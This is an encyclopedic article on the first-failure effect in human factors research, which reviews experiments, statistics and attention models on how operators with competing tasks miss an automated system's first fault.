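# The first-failure effect in automated systems: why operators with competing goals often miss an automation's first fault

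## What is the first-failure effect?

The first-failure effect is a proposed tendency for people to handle an automated system's first failure worse than its later ones. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The usual setting is a job in which one person supervises automation while doing other work by hand.

An operator in a simulated cockpit might have two manual tasks, keeping a drifting marker on a target and pumping fuel between tanks so that none runs low. An automated monitor watches the engine gauges and deals with any reading that goes out of range. For forty minutes it catches every fault. Then a temperature needle leaves its normal range and the monitor does nothing. The gauge is in plain view, and someone with no other duties would probably spot the problem. But the operator is busy with the drifting marker and a tank that is getting low,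 and takes several minutes to notice.

The theory attributes this miss to a decline in checking. Steering and fuel need constant attention, and neglecting either has immediate, visible effects. Checking the gauges takes time from both tasks and, as long as the monitor works, reveals nothing new. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe a feedback loop in which correct performance raises trust, trust reduces the effort people put into checking, and the absence of any penalty reinforces the reduction. By the time the first failure occurs, the operator is checking so little that they miss it or find it late. Discovering it lowers their trust and restores checking, so they catch the next one.

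The last part of the chain depends on the operator finding out about the failure. If the needle drifts back into range before anyone looks, the operator won't know anything went wrong and will be just as inattentive at the next failure. In Reichenbach and colleagues' laboratory task, a warning light stayed red after a participant accepted a wrong diagnosis, so the participant could see the error. Real systems may not provide such clear feedback.

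Trust is also less closely tied to behaviour than the chain implies. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers who named the effect, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, he writes that the two often correlate only weakly because people with too much to do will depend on automation they do not trust.

Merlo, Wickens and Yeh introduced the term "first-failure effect" in 2000, in research on how people use automated cues that are not fully reliable. Some later accounts use it for the fall in trust after a first failure. In the sense that matters for safety, it means that people detect or handle the first failure worse than later, comparable ones. The fall in trust partly explains why they do better afterwards. In a 2010 review of research on complacency and bias, Parasuraman and Manzey judged the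 evidence for the effect "equivocal".

### Two claims under one name

Part of the trouble is that discussions of the effect often run together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that people miss the first failure of an automated system more often than later ones. Testing this requires at least two comparable failures. If the first is subtle and the second glaring, a difference in detection would not support the claim. Within one session, a person also meets the second failure after more practice, and may be more tired by then. A cleaner test gives two groups the same failure at the same moment, when only one group has met a failure before.

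The other claim is that people miss a lone failure under automation more often than they would miss the same event if they were watching the gauges themselves. Testing this requires a control group that works without the automation. A single-failure experiment, in which the automation fails only once, suits this comparison well, but it cannot show that people miss first failures more often than later ones because it includes no later failures.

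Some invented numbers show that either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that people who watch the gauges by hand miss 20% of faults. If people with the automated monitor miss 50% of first failures and 50% of fifth failures, automation has made them worse at catching faults, but there is no first-failure effect. If they miss 20% of first failures and 5% of later ones, there is a first-failure effect, but even at the first failure they do no worse than people watching by hand. The causal chain predicts that both claims hold, with miss rates of something like 50% at the first failure and 20% after it.

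Even that pattern would not establish the cause. The operator may catch the second failure because they check more often, as the chain implies, or because they learned from the first what a failure looks like. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to record how often the operator checks the automation as well as whether they detect each failure.

### What counts as first

"First" means first in the operator's experience. A monitor may have failed a hundred times across a fleet of aircraft and still produce a first failure for each new operator. Wickens calls such an event a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a very rare event that people do not expect. The typical user never encounters a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users.

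A person's first failure can come five minutes into a session or five years into a job. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment that separately varied whether a failure was a person's first and how early it came. (Reichenbach and colleagues had reported the same experiment more briefly.) Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Whenever something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels and flow rates before confirming it. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, after five correct ones in a row for half of the students and after twenty for the other half. Within each half, some students had already met a wrong diagnosis at the start, and for the rest the one at the end was their first.

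Students were more likely to follow the wrong advice when it was the aid's first failure for them (20.4%) than when it was the second (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference. Among students meeting their first failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple reading of the chain. The groups are too small to make much of this reversal, but the result doesn't support the idea that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes the first failure worse.

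Knowing that a system can fail is different from having seen it fail. Reichenbach and colleagues told all their students beforehand that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. A fifth of those who had not experienced a failure still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a failure that an instructor stages in training counts as a first failure if the trainee notices it.

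### Misses, silence and the degree of automation

The engine monitor in the opening example failed to detect a fault. This error is called an automation miss, and it gives the operator no warning to respond to. The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning when there is no fault. Operators tend to discover false alarms because they respond and find nothing wrong. Too many false alarms produce what Wickens and others call the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the alarm or turn it off.

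A silent failure is a failure that the automation does not announce, such as when an autopilot stops holding altitude without sounding a tone. A silent failure can also be gradual. Tan and colleagues describe automation whose reliability drops with no explicit sign, so operators have to infer the drop from sparse and partly random errors while they carry on with the task. It may then be hard even to tell which error was the first failure. Operators' own checks are so important because often nothing else will reveal a silent failure.

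The wrong diagnoses in the life-support experiment were a different kind of failure. An alarm had already alerted the students to a fault, and the aid then misidentified it. Findings about wrong diagnoses may not apply to a monitor that fails to signal a fault.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the automation does. Manzey and colleagues give the example of a master alarm, which signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the specific problem has a higher degree of automation, and one that also advises the operator on what to do has a higher degree still. At the highest degree, the system decides and acts without the operator. Wickens uses a lumberjack's saying, "the higher the tree, the harder it falls," to argue that more automation brings more benefit while it works and more harm when it fails.

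First failures do not always fit the lumberjack idea. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids: one only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the most automated also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Up to half of the students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, whichever aid they had. This is a fairly weak test of the idea, though, because all three aids offered the same diagnoses and differed only in the help they gave afterwards.

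### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking other information. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots often followed an aid's wrong advice about dealing with ice on the aircraft, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. An operator who assumes an engine is healthy because its monitor shows no alert has the same bias.

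The bias can occur even when operators look at the right information. Eleven students in the life-support experiment followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". If they are right, "checks the automation less" in the causal chain has to include paying less attention as well as looking less, and a record of where people looked will understate the problem.

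Automation complacency occurs when people detect fewer malfunctions in an automated task than they would doing it by hand, because they monitor it too little. If operators catch eight in ten gauge faults when they watch the gauges themselves, but only four in ten when an automated system monitors them, the difference suggests complacency. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, since someone who accepts a diagnosis without checking it is also monitoring too little. "Complacency" is the more natural term for supervising a process that runs by itself, and "bias" for taking advice.

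Some researchers do not accept complacency as a scientific concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Calling operators complacent also blames them, regardless of how the system's design contributed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure constructs of this kind through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and can prove claims about them false. However, they were defending situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust, rather than complacency.

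The same defence works for complacency if researchers measure monitoring separately from the misses it should explain. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the miss is both what complacency explains and the evidence for it. Reichenbach and colleagues avoided this by counting how many of the necessary readings students opened while the aid was still giving correct diagnoses. In the groups with the long run of correct diagnoses, students who had already met a failure opened 97.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't. Equal figures would have counted against the explanation. The figures don't measure anyone's character, since an operator with limited attention may be right to give it to steering and fuel. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend studying characteristics of performance rather than inferred states of mind, so the two camps disagree less about what to measure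 than the argument suggests.

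## How is the effect tested, and are first failures handled worse than later ones?

It is hard to test whether people handle first failures worse than later ones, because a person can experience an automated system's first failure only once. Researchers can't average hundreds of results from each volunteer, as they can in studies of memory for faces. In the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students trained on two separate days and half of them then worked with the aid for two hours, but each student produced only one result, which was whether they followed the wrong diagnosis. Repeating the measurement requires a new person, or at least a system that the same person has never used. This difficulty accounts for some of the disagreement about whether people handle first failures worse.

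### One result per person

Suppose 20 people supervise an engine monitor that works perfectly until it lets one fault through, and 10 of them miss the fault. The estimated miss rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from about 27% to 73%. That range is too wide to tell whether users would catch most such faults or miss most of them.

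Comparing two miss rates takes many more people. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). If people miss 50% of first failures and 30% of second ones, the numerator is (1.36 + 0.57)², or about 3.72. Dividing by 0.2² gives 93 people per group.

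With 20 people per group, the chance of detecting the same 20-point difference is about one in four at best, so about three in four such experiments would report no significant difference even though the effect was real and large. Anyone who simply counted those results would wrongly conclude that first failures are handled no worse than later ones. Smaller effects soon require impractically large groups. For example, telling 50% from 40% takes nearly 390 people per group.

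Adding more failures to each session mainly improves the estimate for later failures, because each participant has only one first failure. If 20 people each meet ten failures, the experimenter has 180 later failures but only 20 first ones.

### What researchers compare and measure

The most direct test compares how people handle a first failure with how they handle a later one. Testing the same people on both needs fewer participants than testing separate groups, because each person serves as their own control, but practice and fatigue build up between the two failures. Reichenbach and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups.

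Other experiments compare people who have automation with people who do the task by hand. Both groups must face two events for this comparison to help show whether people handle first failures worse than later ones. The manual group then shows how much people improve from the first event to the second when they have no automation to become wary of.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead varied when a single failure occurred. If people miss a late failure more often than an early one, the automation's long run without faults may have made them less attentive, but so may the longer time at the screen. Because each person sees only one failure, this design can't be used to compare first failures with later ones. Bowden and colleagues (2023) also used a single failure, but varied how reliable people expected the automation to be.

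Researchers also have to choose what to record. Misses matter most for safety, but response times carry more statistical information, because a count of misses doesn't distinguish someone who notices a fault after four seconds from someone who takes nine. However, people who never notice the fault have no response time. If the slowest people miss the first failure altogether, the average for everyone else may still look good, so response times are hard to interpret without the miss rate.

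Gaze and checking have a big advantage over both because an experimenter can record them throughout the session, including the long stretch before anything goes wrong. An eye tracker can show that a person looked at the gauges every ten seconds at the start and once a minute by the end, but not whether they took in what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues recorded checks without an eye tracker. Their display hid the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs until the student clicked on one, then showed it for ten seconds, so the computer logged every check.

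Whether a study finds an effect can depend on what it measures. Reichenbach and colleagues measured checking by the share of the necessary readings that students opened and by the time they took to accept or reject the diagnosis. Students who had met a failure opened more of the readings but did not take significantly longer to decide. Had the researchers recorded only the time, they would have found no sign that an early failure changed how students checked the aid.

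### What can mimic the effect

Practice is the simplest alternative explanation. People who are new to a simulator have to concentrate on the controls, but an hour later they have attention to spare. If they miss the first failure and catch the second, practice may be the only reason. Manzey and colleagues judge that strong practice effects, along with differences in time pressure, prevent a clear interpretation of an experiment by Lorenz and others, in which users of a more highly automated aid coped better after the automation broke down completely.

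Fatigue usually makes people worse at handling the second failure, so it can hide a first-failure effect in an experiment that compares first and second failures. But in an experiment that compares an early failure with a late one, fatigue can be mistaken for the effect of a long period without failures.

The two failures may also differ in difficulty. An AI coding agent might first produce code that will not run and later produce code that runs but gives wrong answers. Laboratory experiments can control for this by reversing the order of the failures for half of the participants, so that each failure comes first equally often.

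Volunteers may also work out that the experiment is about failures. They know that somebody designed the session, so after one odd event many will guess that another is coming. They become more watchful, as the theory predicts, but they do so because they have understood the experiment. An operator at work has no such clue. Asking participants about the first failure before they meet the second makes this problem much worse.

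Comparing first and second failures can also mislead if the second-failure rate includes only people who noticed the first. Researchers might restrict it this way because, in theory, a first failure restores checking only in people who find out about it. But those people were probably better at monitoring to begin with. In a NASA experiment described below, 70% of the 60 participants missed the first event and 50% missed the second. Among the 18 who caught the first event, only 3 (17%) missed the second, so comparing their rate with the original 70% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

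### Evidence for the effect

The term comes from an experiment on target cueing. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh had people search a scene for military targets with the help of an automated cue that marked where a target was likely to be. Such a cue saves time unless it is wrong and draws attention to the wrong place. Following a wrong cue did the most harm when the cueing first failed. After that, people relied on the cue less, and later errors did less harm.

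This fits the theory well, but target cueing is a particular kind of automation. A wrong cue pulls attention away from the target, whereas a monitor that fails to report an engine fault leaves the operator's attention where it was. People also get practice as they meet one wrong cue after another, so part of the improvement may not come from learning to distrust the cue.

Researchers also cite an experiment on battlefield decisions as support. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people choose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others gave increasing help with the decision itself. The aids were right 60% or 80% of the time. According to Manzey and colleagues, accurate advice improved performance, while inaccurate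 advice made decisions less accurate than they were with no aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best decision.

At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the aid that only organised information. At 60%, it reduced accuracy with both types. This result compares rare failures with frequent ones, not first failures with later ones, though people understandably cite it in support of the first-failure effect because someone who rarely meets a failure has less reason to check. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives wrong advice on about one decision in five, so its users soon get past their first failure. However many decisions the 18 participants made, they could supply only 18 first failures with any one aid, and some of those were not the participant's first failure in the experiment. The study is therefore weak evidence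 for the first-failure effect.

The best direct test is the life-support experiment, in which 9 of 44 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis when it was their first failure and 2 of 44 did so when it was their second. Reichenbach and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The final failure came at the same point for students who had and had not met an earlier one, so practice and fatigue were nearly equal. The aid was always right in the practice trial, so students had not already seen it fail. The researchers also told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks but stopped after one or four, so nobody could guess that the final test was coming.

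Even so, the result is fragile. The difference of 16 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 29 points, so the true effect could be very large or too small to matter. If one more student in the experienced groups had followed the wrong advice, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Nearly all of the difference also came from the students who had the short run of five correct diagnoses. Among them, none of those who had already seen a failure followed the wrong advice, compared with six of those who had not. After twenty correct diagnoses, the figures were two and three. Perhaps the benefit of having seen a failure fades as correct diagnoses accumulate, but with groups of 22, the pattern could just as easily be chance.

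The evidence that an early failure increased checking comes from the students with the long run, and in those groups the two error rates were almost the same. Reichenbach and colleagues therefore linked experience of a failure to more checking and to fewer errors, but mostly in different students, so their data don't show that the extra checking prevented the errors.

NASA researchers ran a larger within-person comparison, reported in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots go through the last five minutes of a landing twice. Twenty watched while automation flew the aircraft, twenty steered while automation held the speed, and twenty controlled both by hand. About ten seconds before touchdown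 on the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. On the second landing, a small plane flew into the airspace above the runway.

Forty-two of the 60 participants (70%) missed the truck and 30 (50%) missed the plane. Fifteen people missed the first and caught the second, and only three did the reverse. If people were equally likely to change in either direction, a split that lopsided would turn up less than once in a hundred experiments, so the improvement is probably not chance. Most of it occurred among people who were only watching the automation:

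| Who flew the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the plane | Changed from missing to catching | Changed from catching to missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 17 of 20 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 | 0 |
| Person steered, automation held speed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 5 | 2 |
| Person only | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 | 1 |

The automation never failed in this experiment, although the result resembles a first-failure effect. It flew the aircraft correctly on both landings and was not meant to detect vehicles. The participants missed an unexpected event outside the aircraft. The experiment bears on the theory only by analogy, to the extent that people who let automation fly also stop looking out of the window.

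The comparison between the two landings has other weaknesses. The truck always came first, so the plane may just have been easier to see. Between landings, participants also answered a questionnaire that asked, "Did you see anything on or above the landing runway?" This gave anyone who had missed the truck a strong hint about where to look. Kennedy and colleagues intended this because they wanted to find out whether people could use the experience. But it weakens the comparison as a test of the first-failure effect, because participants were reacting to the question as well as to the event.

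The manual group provides a little evidence that the improvement under automation did not come from an easier second event or a revealing question. Its members saw the same truck and plane and answered the same questions, so either should have helped them too, yet they barely improved. Kennedy and colleagues argue that people flying by hand had no attention to spare and so could not act on what they had learned, while people watching the automation could. Workload ratings support this explanation. On the second landing, mental demand and effort rose for people with full automation, while overall workload fell for the other two groups.

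If that explanation is right, the manual group is a poor control for the questionnaire. It received the same hint but could not use it, so its failure to improve does not rule out that the hint helped the full-automation group. The difference between the groups is also less certain than the percentages make it look. Of the people who missed the truck, 8 of 17 with full automation later caught the plane, against 2 of 15 flying by hand. That difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in an exact test (p of about 0.06).

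### Evidence against the effect

*Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) reports an experiment in which pilots had to avoid other aircraft using a cockpit display that showed nearby traffic and predicted where it was heading. Some predictions were wrong. The pilots did not handle the first wrong predictions clearly worse than later ones, so reviewers count the experiment as evidence against the first-failure effect.

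The type of display may be part of the reason. A pilot trying to avoid another aircraft is already watching it, and its actual movement appears on the same screen as the prediction, so the pilot can notice an error without checking another instrument. The first-failure theory concerns people whose attention has drifted elsewhere, and these pilots had good reason to keep watching the traffic. Their performance suggests a limit to the effect more than it refutes it.

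Thackray and Touchstone reported a mixed result in *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (1989). Their participants watched simulated air traffic for two hours and looked for aircraft in conflict. Some had a computer aid, which failed once early in the session and once late. People using the aid responded somewhat more slowly to its first failure, but detected conflicts no less accurately than people without it.

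People responded somewhat more slowly to the first failure but were no more likely to miss it, so whether this supports the effect depends on whether slower responses count as worse handling. In air traffic control, a few seconds can matter. Fatigue can't explain the slow responses, because the first failure came early, before people had much chance to tire, but lack of practice could. The first failure may also have surprised people who were watching the screen and needed a moment to work out what was happening, so a slow response does not by itself show that someone had stopped checking.

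### Why the results differ

Competing work is the difference most important to the theory. Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only the traffic to watch. The students in the life-support experiment also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute. A first failure would plausibly cause more trouble in the busier setting, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides only weak evidence.

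The NASA results complicate this. People with the heaviest workload missed about as many second events as first ones, while those who only had to watch improved the most. A heavy workload may make a first failure easy to miss and also keep the operator from doing better on the next one. If so, the gap between first and later failures would be largest for people who are attending to something else but could shift their attention back. An overloaded operator might miss both failures, which would be bad for safety but would not be a first-failure effect.

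The experiments also used different kinds of failure. Much of the evidence for the effect comes from wrong advice or misleading cues, which people receive while they are already dealing with the problem. Experiments on wrong diagnoses don't show whether the effect is stronger or weaker for automation misses, which come with no such prompt. It might be stronger because the prompt is missing, or weaker if operators often fail to discover the first miss and so have no reason to do better on the second.

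The literature gives limited support to failure frequency as another explanation. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and found only a weak relationship between how reliable an aid was and how much its failures harmed performance. They considered the harm from the first failure separately from the harm from later ones, which is sensible because an average over all failures will hide a first-failure effect if most of them are later ones.

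Chance probably explains much of what is left. Manzey and colleagues report that the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% across closely related experiments with simulated life-support systems. When the miss rate varies that much between similar experiments, comparing first failures in one with later failures in another is nearly useless. Small experiments that compare the two properly will still often disagree, whether or not the effect exists.

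When an aid gives wrong advice, people probably handle the first failure worse than the next. The main evidence is the life-support experiment, and the cueing research also supports this. The size of the difference is very uncertain, and the air traffic results suggest that it can be a short delay with no loss of accuracy. For automation misses, the claim is still mostly a prediction. The NASA experiment makes it plausible that people watching automation improve after one unexpected event, but its participants had a questionnaire to alert them, and the automation they were watching never failed.

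## How do competing goals draw attention away from the automation?

According to the first-failure theory, operators are hardly checking the automation by the time it first fails, because they have turned their attention to other tasks. Someone who supervises an engine monitor while steering and pumping fuel can look closely at only one display at a time. Because of the other tasks, they may not look at the gauges while a needle is out of range, or may look and not notice it.

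### What draws the eyes to a display

Wickens and others have built a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In the version that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe, the four add up to determine how strongly a display attracts the eyes:

pull = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

Salience (S) is how much the display stands out from its background. Effort (EF) is how much work it takes to move the eyes to the display, which grows with distance. Expectancy (EX) is how likely the viewer thinks the display is to show something new, so it is high for a display that changes quickly. Value (V) is the priority of the display's task multiplied by the relevance of an event on the display to that task. The lower-case letters are weights. In a simple version of the model, each display's share of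 looks is its pull divided by the total pull of all displays.

The table applies the formula to engine gauges beside a tracking display. The numbers are invented and every weight is 1.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Pull | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | the rest |
| Gauges, watched by hand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 in 3 |
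| Gauges, with an automated monitor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 in 9 |

Automation lowers expectancy because the operator rarely sees anything on the gauges that needs a response. It also lowers value because the operator now has to act on a fault only if the monitor fails to deal with it. The operator looks at the gauges two-thirds less often, although they are as easy to see as before and the steering is no harder.

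Operators look away from the gauges only because they also have a tracking display to watch. Without it, they would look only at the gauges, however weakly the gauges attracted attention. This fits what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993, that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. The model could also explain why operators might do better after a first failure, since discovering one should raise both expectancy and value.

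SEEV predicts gaze well. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of small aircraft divided their viewing time between displays, and 75% in a simulated Boeing 747 with a highly automated cockpit. But researchers set the model's expectancy and value parameters themselves, so a good fit doesn't prove that pilots hold those expectations.

An extended version, N-SEEV, predicts whether people will notice an event. It moves a simulated eye around the cockpit twice a second and counts an event as missed if the eye has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds. Wickens and colleagues chose that limit because it best fit earlier data. They set expectancy to zero for a first failure and to 0.2 for later ones. The model correctly predicted more misses for first failures, but it underestimated the gap that experiments with pilots had found. One explanation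 they offer is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, beyond being less expected. Another is that more of the first-failure experiments used a display that tends to hold pilots' eyes inside the cockpit.

### How often a look catches a fault

Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and the operator looks at the gauges every 40 seconds. The fault can begin at any moment between two looks, but it will still be showing at the next look only if it begins in the last 10 seconds before it. The chance of seeing it is 10/40, or 25%. In general, when the gap between looks (T) is at least as long as the fault lasts (D):

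chance of catching the fault = q × D/T

Here q is the chance that the operator notices the fault when they look at it. The 25% figure assumes that q is 1. If q is 0.8, the operator will catch 20% of all faults.

When faults are brief, how often operators check the automation greatly affects how many faults they catch. If each fault lasts 10 seconds and operators always notice what they see, looking every 10 seconds catches every fault and looking every 20 seconds catches half. Operators catch fewer if they look at irregular intervals. With looks at random moments, they catch about 63% of faults when the average gap is 10 seconds and about 22% when it is 40 seconds.

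Infrequent checking matters less when a fault persists until someone deals with it. An operator who looks every 40 seconds will find such a fault after 20 seconds on average, so the result is a delay instead of a miss. Many experiments on complacency count such delays as misses. They use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation that combines tracking, fuel management and engine gauges. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a version in which the automation normally corrects abnormal readings. If the automation fails to correct one and the participant does not respond within 10 seconds, the gauge resets itself and a miss is recorded. Someone who would have looked two seconds later gets the same score as someone who would never have looked. High miss rates in these experiments are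 therefore weak evidence of how operators would respond to a fault that persisted.

Participants also received no notice of their misses, so an overlooked first failure could not restore their checking.

### When it makes sense to check rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that operators may be right to look at the gauges less often if looking takes time from other work and seldom reveals anything. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several displays will miss some events, so missing one does not show that they were monitoring badly.

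Suppose an operator loses 1 point in steering performance for each look at the gauges and 500 points for each missed fault. Faults last 10 seconds, and the operator looks at most once every 10 seconds. The benefit of a look is then 500 points multiplied by the chance that a fault needing the operator is showing at that moment.

When the operator monitors by hand and a fault occurs every two minutes, that chance is 10/120. A look is worth about 42 points, far more than the operator gives up by looking. With automation that lets one fault through per hour, the chance is 10/3,600 and a look is worth about 1.4 points, so looking is still barely worthwhile. If only one fault gets through every ten hours, a look is worth about 0.14 points. The operator would then do best never to look, and would miss every failure.

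The conclusion depends heavily on how serious a missed fault is. If an operator loses 10,000 points for missing a fault, a look is worth 2.8 points even with the most reliable automation. The person who decides how often to look may also not be the one harmed by a missed fault. A passenger would presumably mind a missed engine fault more than untidy steering.

Operators also have to judge how often the automation fails, and a clean record can mislead them. Automation that fails once an hour on average will still get through about 37% of hours without failing. After such an hour, an operator might reasonably conclude that checking the automation is a waste of time when it is slightly worthwhile, and so check too rarely.

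Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to work out an optimal rate of checking before calling any operator complacent. In Moray's terms, an operator who checks less often than this is complacent, one who checks at the optimal rate is "eutectic" (well adjusted), and one who checks more often is sceptical. Like Dekker and Hollnagel, Moray and Inagaki were concerned about blame. They warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). Telling operators to be vigilant will not help if the cockpit gives them more to watch than anyone could.

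Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the optimal rate for looking at each task in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They assumed that each look lasts one second and takes in only one task. They had people look at each task at a fixed pace, set by a metronome, to find out how performance fell as looks became rarer. For each task they fitted a curve of performance loss that ran from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure, so missing every automation failure counted as much as keeping the aircraft permanently off target. The total loss was lowest when people looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every 8.5 seconds.

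No participant could have kept this up, because they also had to look down at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson used the optimum as a reference point rather than a target. They compared it with eye-tracking records from 24 people who had worked with the simulation for two hours. The participants whose automation was consistently reliable had the least efficient pattern of looking, well short of the optimum, but two of the other three groups also fell significantly short. All the groups tended to become more efficient over time, although this trend did not quite reach statistical significance. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring, because complacency should have made it worse over time.

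Whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on how the researcher defines the cost of poor monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson defined it as the share of automation failures that a person missed. In each ten-minute block, the more reliable automation failed twice and the less reliable automation failed seven times, so one missed failure added half of the maximum cost in the first case and a seventh in the second. As a result, the optimal rate of looking was almost the same for both. If each missed failure had carried a fixed cost, as in the calculation above, the optimal rate would have been lower for the more reliable automation, and the people who looked least might have come closer to it. Bagheri and Jamieson had some reason to use shares, since they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important.

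Operators don't have to do any of these calculations to behave as if they had. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model made of simple connected units that adjust with experience. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the influence of task complexity. If gradual learning like this explains how people behave, we can evaluate the result by asking whether it was a rational choice, but we learn little about what they were thinking.

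### A single failure among three tasks

The attention account predicts that people will miss more failures when they have other tasks, even if the automated display is the same. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested this with one failure per session. One group did all three tasks in a flight simulation, tracking and managing fuel while also monitoring the engine gauges, which the automation handled. Another group used the same simulation but only monitored the engines. A third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal. Sessions lasted 30 minutes, and the failure came in either the first or last ten minutes.

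People who had all three tasks were more likely to detect the failure when it came early than when it came late. Those who only monitored the engines detected it equally well in both periods. Both groups had the same engine display and session length, so the other tasks must have contributed to the busier group's decline, which time alone can't explain.

But the third group, which had no other task, also did worse late in the session, so attention can drift from the automation even without competing goals. Watching a simple display for a rare event is tedious, and many studies of vigilance have found that people get worse at it over time. Perhaps the engine gauges gave the second group enough to look at to keep their minds on the task.

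Molloy and Parasuraman also compared automated and manual monitoring among people who had all three tasks. They were worse at detecting the automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand. Researchers attribute this poorer detection to complacency, and it appeared even though the automation failed only once. However, people who monitor by hand have to deal with the malfunctions themselves, so they see more of them and have more reason to expect another. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of handing over the task from the effect of how often something goes wrong.

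This experiment supports an earlier part of the theory, that operators can shift their attention away from an automated display during half an hour of flawless operation and are more likely to do so when they have other tasks. Because the experiment included only one failure, it can't be used to compare first failures with later ones.

### Changing priorities without changing the tasks

Adding a task gives people more work as well as another goal. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the goals by keeping the tasks the same and changing how much each one matters.

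In *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack had 48 participants track a moving cursor, watch gauges, answer radio calls and manage fuel in an open-source version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The instructions were to put tracking first in simulated storms and to treat all the tasks as equally important in good weather. Stasch and Mack describe putting tracking first as a stable mode of cognitive control, in which people hold on to one goal and ignore distractions. They describe treating the tasks equally as a flexible mode, in which people switch readily between goals but are easier to distract.

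In the stable mode, people tracked more accurately but detected fewer gauge events (an average of 4.7, against 5.4 in the flexible mode) and responded to fewer radio calls (1.4 against 1.7). The tasks on the screen were the same in both modes, so this is fairly direct evidence that giving one goal priority makes people miss more in their other tasks.

The experiment is less informative about automation failures, because Stasch and Mack automated the tracking task and left people to monitor the gauges themselves. The tracking automation worked reliably in one condition, failed half the time in another, and was absent in a third. When it failed, people in the stable mode tracked more accurately in the first two seconds after taking over. Concentrating on the high-priority task therefore helps when that task is the automated one. The first-failure theory concerns the opposite case, in which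 automation handles the task that people attend to least.

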